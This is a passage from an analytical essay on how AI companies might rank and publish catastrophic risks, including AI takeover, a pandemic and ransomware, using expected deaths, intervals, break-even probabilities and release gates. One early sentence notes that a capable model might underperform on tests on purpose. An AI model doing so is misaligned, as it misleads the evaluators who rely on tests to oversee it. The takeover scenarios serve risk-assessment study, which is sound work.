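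A made-up example shows how much a framework can leave out. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous ability. The company's tests miss the ability 20% of the time, and when they do detect it, the safeguards fail 5% of the time. The chance of an unguarded dangerous ability is then:

10% × (20% + 80% × 5%) = 2.4%

Missed detections account for 2 of those 2.4 percentage points, so even a detailed description of a company's safeguards could cover only a sixth of the problem. Collman and colleagues emphasise that a test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training may bring out more and a capable model might underperform on purpose.

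They also want companies to estimate the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a very different response from a 0.2% chance. They point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the probability at which it would stop.

A company could reply that an invented number is worse than none because readers will trust it too much. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company with a model to sell has a reason to produce low estimates. Both risks are real, but they apply to verbal ratings too, and a self-serving "low" is harder to prove wrong than a number. Companies have also moved some way toward giving numbers since the essay appeared, as Anthropic's odds for new types of weapon show.

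The essay is less persuasive where it suggests that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable. That suggestion reflects a belief that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, and the surveys show that most researchers don't share it. But the case for publishing an estimate doesn't depend on that belief. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny should also want the company to say so in a form that others can check.

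### Working with poor probabilities

An interval represents the uncertainty better than a single figure. Based on the tournament's near-term forecasts, E3's interval would run from about 18,000 expected deaths a year, on the superforecasters' estimate, to about 880,000 on the experts'. The pandemic estimate of 25,000 falls within that range and needs an interval too. Showing only the two invented point estimates, 800,000 and 25,000, would make the ranking of the two risks look far more certain than it is.

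Intervals don't say which risk to address first. For that, an assessor can calculate a break-even probability, the likelihood at which two entries change places:

break-even likelihood of E3 = (likelihood of E2 × deaths in E2) ÷ deaths in E3 = (0.5% × 5 million) ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 320,000

Managers then only have to agree on whether the annual probability of takeover is above or below 1 in 320,000. Those whose estimates are as far apart as 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 can agree that it is above.

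The break-even probability depends on the estimates used to calculate it and on the safeguards available. If the pandemic's expected deaths were ten times higher, it would rise to 1 in 32,000. If the money needed to make E3 1% less likely could instead make the pandemic 10% less likely, the two safeguards would save equal numbers of lives when E3's likelihood was 1 in 32,000. E4 has no break-even probability until someone decides how the permanent loss of power compares with death.

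An assessor who can't choose between two forecasts can also average them, weighted by how likely each is to be right. With the superforecasters' near-term 1 in 450,000 and the experts' 1 in 9,100, the average passes the break-even point once the experts' figure has more than about a 1-in-120 chance of being right. So to put the pandemic first, the assessor has to be almost sure that the experts are wrong, not just find the superforecasters more convincing.

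This is a strong argument for taking E3 seriously. But it has the same weakness as other arguments from tiny probabilities, because anyone can raise the average by asserting a high enough figure. An assessor should therefore give weight only to estimates with some stated reasoning, and apply the same test to high estimates for the pandemic.

Another option is to look for better evidence before spending the money. Suppose a company can afford either a safeguard that halves the pandemic's likelihood, preventing 12,500 expected deaths a year, or one that reduces the likelihood of E3 by 5%. The second safeguard prevents about 44,000 expected deaths a year if the experts are right and about 900 if the superforecasters are. A company that considers the two groups equally likely to be right expects the second safeguard to prevent about 22,450 deaths a year, so it chooses that one.

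If the company could first find out who was right, it would choose the E3 safeguard in one case and the pandemic safeguard in the other, and would prevent 28,250 expected deaths a year on average. That is about 5,800 more than it could prevent without the information, before subtracting the harm from any delay.

Real studies rarely provide that kind of answer. The company would change its choice only if its confidence in the experts fell from 50% to below about 27%, so a study that could lower it only to 45% would not affect this decision. The collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters suggests that most studies of takeover risk in the near future will also shift confidence too little. A larger version of the Hong trial, with current models and trained biologists, might do more to change the order of the risks, because it could change the pandemic's estimated likelihood by a large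 factor within a year or so.

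## What each method does to the ranking

The choice of method can change the order of the pandemic (E2) and the takeover that kills everyone (E3), and so could better evidence. With the same five entries and numbers, the pandemic ranks anywhere from first to third depending on the method, and the permanent takeover without deaths (E4) ranks anywhere from second place to last place.

### The five entries side by side

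The table gives each entry's rank under each method. In the last row, each team ranks its own list by expected deaths and then by direct loss.

| Method | E1: ransomware wave | E2: pandemic | E3: takeover that kills everyone | E4: takeover without deaths | E5: contained breakout | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 (tie) | 4 (tie) | Permanent loss of power counts for nothing |
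| Expected direct dollars | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Human extinction costs about one year's output |
| Scores: ranks multiplied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Frequent small harms outrank rare large ones |
| Scores: logarithms added | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Close ranks depend on where the bands fall |
| Lexical priority, extinction only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Ordinary deaths only break ties |
| Lexical priority, permanent takeover included | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Ordinary deaths only break ties |
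| Parallel registers | 2 (misuse) | 1 (misuse) | 1 (control) | 3 (control) | 2 (control) | No order across the lists |

Multiplying ranks is a mistake because it puts ransomware above two events with at least 1,000 times its expected deaths, and no reasonable view of what matters supports that order. The other distortions come from omissions or from disputable value judgements. To correct an omission, for example by giving lost power a value, an assessor has to make a judgement that the method avoided.

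Adding logarithms gives the same order as lexical priority with permanent takeover included, but for different reasons. On the logarithmic scale, E4 is just above the pandemic, and the two would tie if the pandemic were twice as likely. Under lexical priority, E4 would stay ahead even if the pandemic happened in one year out of four. Revising an estimate could therefore make the two rankings differ.

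### Changing the inputs

One test lowers E3's likelihood from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in a million, which reduces its expected deaths from 800,000 to 8,000. Another doubles the weight of lost control. In the scoring method, this gives lost control half the total weight, and deaths and money a quarter each.

| Method | Order if E3's likelihood falls | Order if lost control counts double |
|---|---|---|
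| Expected deaths | E2, E3, E1, then E4 and E5 tied | No change |
| Expected direct dollars | E2, E1, E3, E5, E4 | No change |
| Scores: ranks multiplied | No change | E1 and E3 tied, then E2, E5, E4 |
| Scores: logarithms added | E3 and E4 tied, then E2, E1, E5 | No change |
| Lexical priority, extinction only | No change | No change |
| Lexical priority, permanent takeover included | E4, E3, E2, E1, E5 | No change |
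| Parallel registers | No change | No change |

A ranking can stay the same and still be unreliable. When assessors multiply ranks, E3 keeps the same score after becoming 100 times less likely, because both likelihoods fall in the lowest band. Lexical priority keeps E3 first for a better reason, since E3 is still twice as likely as the pandemic to cause extinction. Parallel registers stay the same because assessors never compared E3 with the pandemic.

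In this test, adding logarithms wrongly scores E3 higher than the pandemic, even though E3 now has fewer expected deaths. This happens because the bands round the pandemic's five million deaths down more than E3's eight billion. If the assessor used the actual death tolls instead of bands, the pandemic would score 3.70 and E3 3.45, which is the right order for expected deaths.

Doubling the weight on lost control changes the ranking little, partly because most of the methods assign lost control no value to double. If an assessor using expected deaths treated 32 people permanently losing power as equal to one death, E4 would tie with the pandemic at 25,000 expected death-equivalents a year. Doubling the value of lost control would then raise E4 to 50,000 and put it ahead.

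Widening the definition of an existential outcome affects only lexical priority, which is meant to put takeover above everything else. Besides moving E4 up to second, a wider definition could put the pandemic, a misuse harm, first. This would happen if the definition included any event that kills more than a million people, because the pandemic is 50 times as likely as either takeover.

In every version that compares all five entries, the contained breakout ranks below ransomware, the pandemic and E3. E4's rank varies much more, from first in one test to last in several others.

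### Release, budgets and public information

Whether these differences in ranking matter depends on what the register is for. Separate limits are enough to decide whether to release a model, provided the company blocks release when any one limit is exceeded. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Established risk management sometimes uses a more flexible principle called "globally at least equivalent", which requires a common scale because it lets an organisation accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere.

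To divide a budget, a company needs to know how much harm each programme would prevent. Suppose one programme cuts the likelihood of the pandemic by 10%, and another of equal cost cuts the likelihood of E3 by 0.1%. The pandemic programme saves 2,500 expected lives a year and the E3 programme saves 800, so the pandemic programme does over three times as much good for the same money, even though E3 is 32 times as large a risk. The E3 programme would have to cut the likelihood of E3 by more than about 0.31% to save more lives than the pandemic programme.

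*Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018), a RAND report that sets out a method for comparing threats to the United States, makes the same distinction. It explains that priorities also depend on existing capabilities, remaining gaps, and the cost and effectiveness of possible solutions. For AI takeover, nobody has good evidence on effectiveness either. The 0.1% in the example could easily be ten times too low, in which case the E3 programme would be the better choice.

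Informing the public is different again, because many people don't judge a risk only by its expected deaths. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1985 study by Slovic and colleagues in which dread and unfamiliarity explained about 50% to 61% of the variation in laypeople's average ratings of how risky hazards were, but only about 4% for experts. The experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. In the 2005 study, 125 laypeople rated 83 environmental hazards, and controllability was one of six factors that predicted the ratings.

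Laypeople might rate a takeover as riskier than its expected deaths suggest. Part of the gap could come from misunderstanding the odds, and part from a reasonable objection to losing control, which expected deaths don't measure. A public register should show several kinds of harm separately so readers can weigh them by their own values.

### Experiments on ranking risks

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tested whether people can rank very different risks consistently. Florig, Morgan and colleagues developed a ranking procedure in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001) because earlier rankings had described risks inconsistently and nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible.

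*Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, a US Environmental Protection Agency project description, explains how the procedure works. Experts first write a summary sheet for each risk, using the same attributes throughout. Small, jury-like groups then rank the risks in two ways. In the holistic ranking, people read the sheets and judge their overall concern about each risk. In the multi-attribute ranking, they say how much each attribute matters to them, and the researchers use those weights to calculate the order. People do this both individually and as a group. The first version covered 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school.

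| Trial | Participants | Risks | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk managers, 2001 | 218 | Health and safety risks at the imaginary school | Reasonably high, but lower for a set of "high-variance" risks |
| US laypeople, 2004 | 23 | 10 hazards in an imaginary county | Reasonably consistent |
| Chinese participants, 2010 | 5 groups of 8 or 9 | 10 environmental hazards in a Chinese city | Consistent |

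*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports the largest trial, in which people and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) added environmental harm, so its sheets described each hazard by 20 attributes. Agreement among participants increased during the exercise, perhaps because the sheets and discussion corrected misconceptions and helped people clarify their values.

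The Chinese trial had similar results. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports some hints of cultural differences, but none that substantially affected how well the method worked. Xu, Florig and DeKay (2011) published the research in a journal as *Evaluating an analytic–deliberative risk-ranking process in a Chinese context*. *Prioritizing Environmental Health Risks in the UAE* (2010) describes the method's first national application, in which groups ranked 14 categories of risk to inform a strategic plan.

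*Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013), a doctoral dissertation, extended the method to disasters and terrorism. Participants ranked pandemic influenza first of ten hazards and cyberattacks last. They disagreed most about terrorist nuclear detonations and accidents with toxic industrial chemicals, which have severe consequences and very uncertain likelihoods. The participants weren't a representative sample, so their ranking is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

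### Risks that nobody has experienced

These trials show that people can rank unlike risks without choosing almost at random, but not that the rankings are correct. The same people read the same sheets for both rankings, so if a sheet made E3 look 100 times too likely, both rankings would contain the error and could still agree perfectly.

People may also find it harder to agree about AI takeover than about school hazards. People with different values can agree on a ranking when one risk is worse in most respects, as the pandemic is when compared with ransomware. E4 and the pandemic are much harder to rank, because E4 is worse for lost control and the pandemic is worse for deaths and money. Their order depends on the kind of weights that Morgan and colleagues' participants disagreed about.

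Discussion may also help less. In the trials it brought people closer to agreement, but the experts and superforecasters who debated AI risk in 2022 barely changed their minds. Both sides already knew the main arguments, so there were probably fewer simple misunderstandings to correct.

The procedure does transfer. A company can describe each risk on the same attributes, have people rank the risks in two ways, and investigate where the two rankings differ. EPA's *2000 Progress Report* (2000), by the Carnegie Mellon researchers, also argues that decision-makers need more than the final order. They need a "thick description" of where people agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. For takeover, that description may be more useful than the ranking.

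The RAND method for homeland security is a useful model for the summary sheets. It gives low, best and high estimates of deaths, injuries and economic damage, for both an average year and the worst plausible episode. It also rates the precision of the estimates by how many powers of ten they span. It leaves any overall ranking to discussion among the department's leaders. Willis and colleagues still had to list the effects of many cyber threats as unknown, and gaps remained for attacks that had never happened.

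Their scales would need extending to cover takeover. The frequency scale stops at once in 1,000 years, but the illustrative register puts each takeover at once in 10,000 years. E4 would get the top rating for disrupting government, the same rating as a five-week disruption affecting two million people.

### A combined design

A company could try to keep the useful parts of all four methods. The following design has five parts:

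1. **Separate gates.** The company files each event by cause on a misuse list or a loss-of-control list, and sets a limit for each list. It releases a model only if the high end of each risk estimate is within its limit.
2. **One logarithmic consequence scale.** The company converts deaths, money and lost power into death-equivalents at published rates. It uses the actual totals, not bands, and each extra point means ten times as much harm.
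3. **Probability intervals.** Every entry has a low and a high likelihood, with the safeguards that the estimate assumes.
4. **A mark for irreversible outcomes.** An entry gets the mark if humanity as a whole could never recover from it. The mark adds no points, but senior managers must review the entry however unlikely it is.
5. **A written judgement.** If the intervals of two entries overlap and a decision depends on their order, a named person chooses one and records the reasons, including what evidence would reverse the choice.

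The next table applies the design to the illustrative register. The intervals for both takeovers use the near-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament, and the other intervals are invented. A death-equivalent is worth $10 million. For E4, each person's permanent loss of power counts as between one-thousandth of a death and a full death.

| Entry | Consequence score | Likelihood per year | Expected death-equivalents per year | Irreversible |
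|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: ransomware wave | 2.7 | 25% to 75% | 140 to 410 | No |
| E2: pandemic | 6.7 | 0.1% to 1% | 5,500 to 55,000 | No |
| E3: takeover that kills everyone | 9.9 | 1 in 450,000 to 1 in 9,100 | 18,000 to 880,000 | Yes |
| E4: takeover without deaths | 6.9 to 9.9 | 1 in 450,000 to 1 in 9,100 | 18 to 880,000 | Yes |
| E5: contained breakout | 0 | 80% to 99% | 0.8 to 1 | No |

The limits in the earlier example were 1,000 expected deaths a year from misuse and a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of takeover. The company fails the misuse gate because the pandemic's expected deaths exceed the limit even at the low end. The combined chance of the two takeovers is between 1 in 225,000 and 1 in 4,550. The low end is within the limit, but the company fails this gate too because the test uses the high end. It could pass the takeover gate by making takeover about 22 times less likely, or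 by finding good evidence that the high estimate is wrong.

The intervals settle the order of six of the ten pairs. The pandemic and E3 both rank above ransomware, and every other entry ranks above the contained breakout. The other four pairs need a written judgement: E3 against the pandemic, and E4 against the pandemic, E3 and ransomware. Most of E4's range comes from the value of lost power, which varies by a factor of 1,000, while the likelihood varies by a factor of about 50. E4 would therefore still be hard to rank if only the forecasts improved.

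Overlapping intervals can also make an order look more doubtful than it is. The intervals for E3 and E4 overlap almost completely, but the register gives both the same likelihood. Whatever that likelihood is, E3 is at least as bad as E4 unless someone thinks permanent loss of power is worse than death. The written judgement for this pair could be one sentence long.

Repeating the earlier tests reverses none of the six settled pairs. If E3's whole interval falls by a factor of 100, to between 180 and 8,800, its order relative to ransomware becomes unsettled, and its order relative to the pandemic remains so. Doubling the value of lost power raises E4's interval but settles no new pair. The wording of "existential" no longer affects the order. A critic could fairly say that the design is stable partly because it settles fewer pairs.

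To set budgets, the company should apply the intervals to the harm each programme prevents. The programme that makes the pandemic 10% less likely would prevent 550 to 5,500 death-equivalents a year, and the one that makes E3 0.1% less likely would prevent 18 to 880. The pandemic programme looks better over most of these ranges, although E3 is probably the larger risk.

### Costs and objections

The design takes more work than a simple ranking. The Carnegie Mellon team found its summary sheets very labour-intensive because each one needed a lot of specific information and then thorough review. A register with 100 entries has 4,950 possible pairs, so the company would have time to write judgements only for those that affect a decision. A team at the company could also widen its interval to keep managers' attention on its risk, or narrow it to get a model released, so someone outside the team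 would have to check the intervals.

Supporters of ranking by expected harm would object that overlapping intervals shouldn't prevent a ranking. If both ends of E3's interval are equally likely, its average is about 449,000 death-equivalents a year, eight times the pandemic's high estimate, so they would put E3 first. This is a good objection, and the written judgement should have to state the averages and explain any departure from them. They would also dislike the gates, which create the same jump in priorities as a fixed ceiling on takeover risk. The "globally at least equivalent" principle would avoid that jump, but it would make every release depend on the least certain numbers in the register.

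People who prefer multi-attribute scoring would say that converting lost power to death-equivalents hides why losing power is bad. A population can lose its rights, its trust in institutions and its ability to change course, and these are different losses. The summary sheets can describe them separately, but the consequence score still combines them. A wide range for the conversion shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

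Supporters of lexical priority would consider the mark too weak, because managers could review E3 every year, record their concern and fund something else. The takeover gate constrains managers somewhat, but only until takeover risk is within its limit. A pandemic that killed everyone would also need its own marked entry, or the mark would cover extinction by takeover but not by misuse.

Supporters of parallel registers would keep the gates but drop the common scale, because they would expect managers to ignore the intervals and remember only that takeover scored 9.9 and ransomware 2.7. That could easily happen, but a company could reduce the risk by using the common scale only for budgets, since the gates already determine release decisions.

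No trial has compared this design with any of the four methods. One could test it by giving several groups the same summary sheets and checking whether their written judgements agree, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did with rankings. If the groups reached opposite conclusions about E4 and gave equally plausible reasons, the written judgement would depend mostly on who was in the group.
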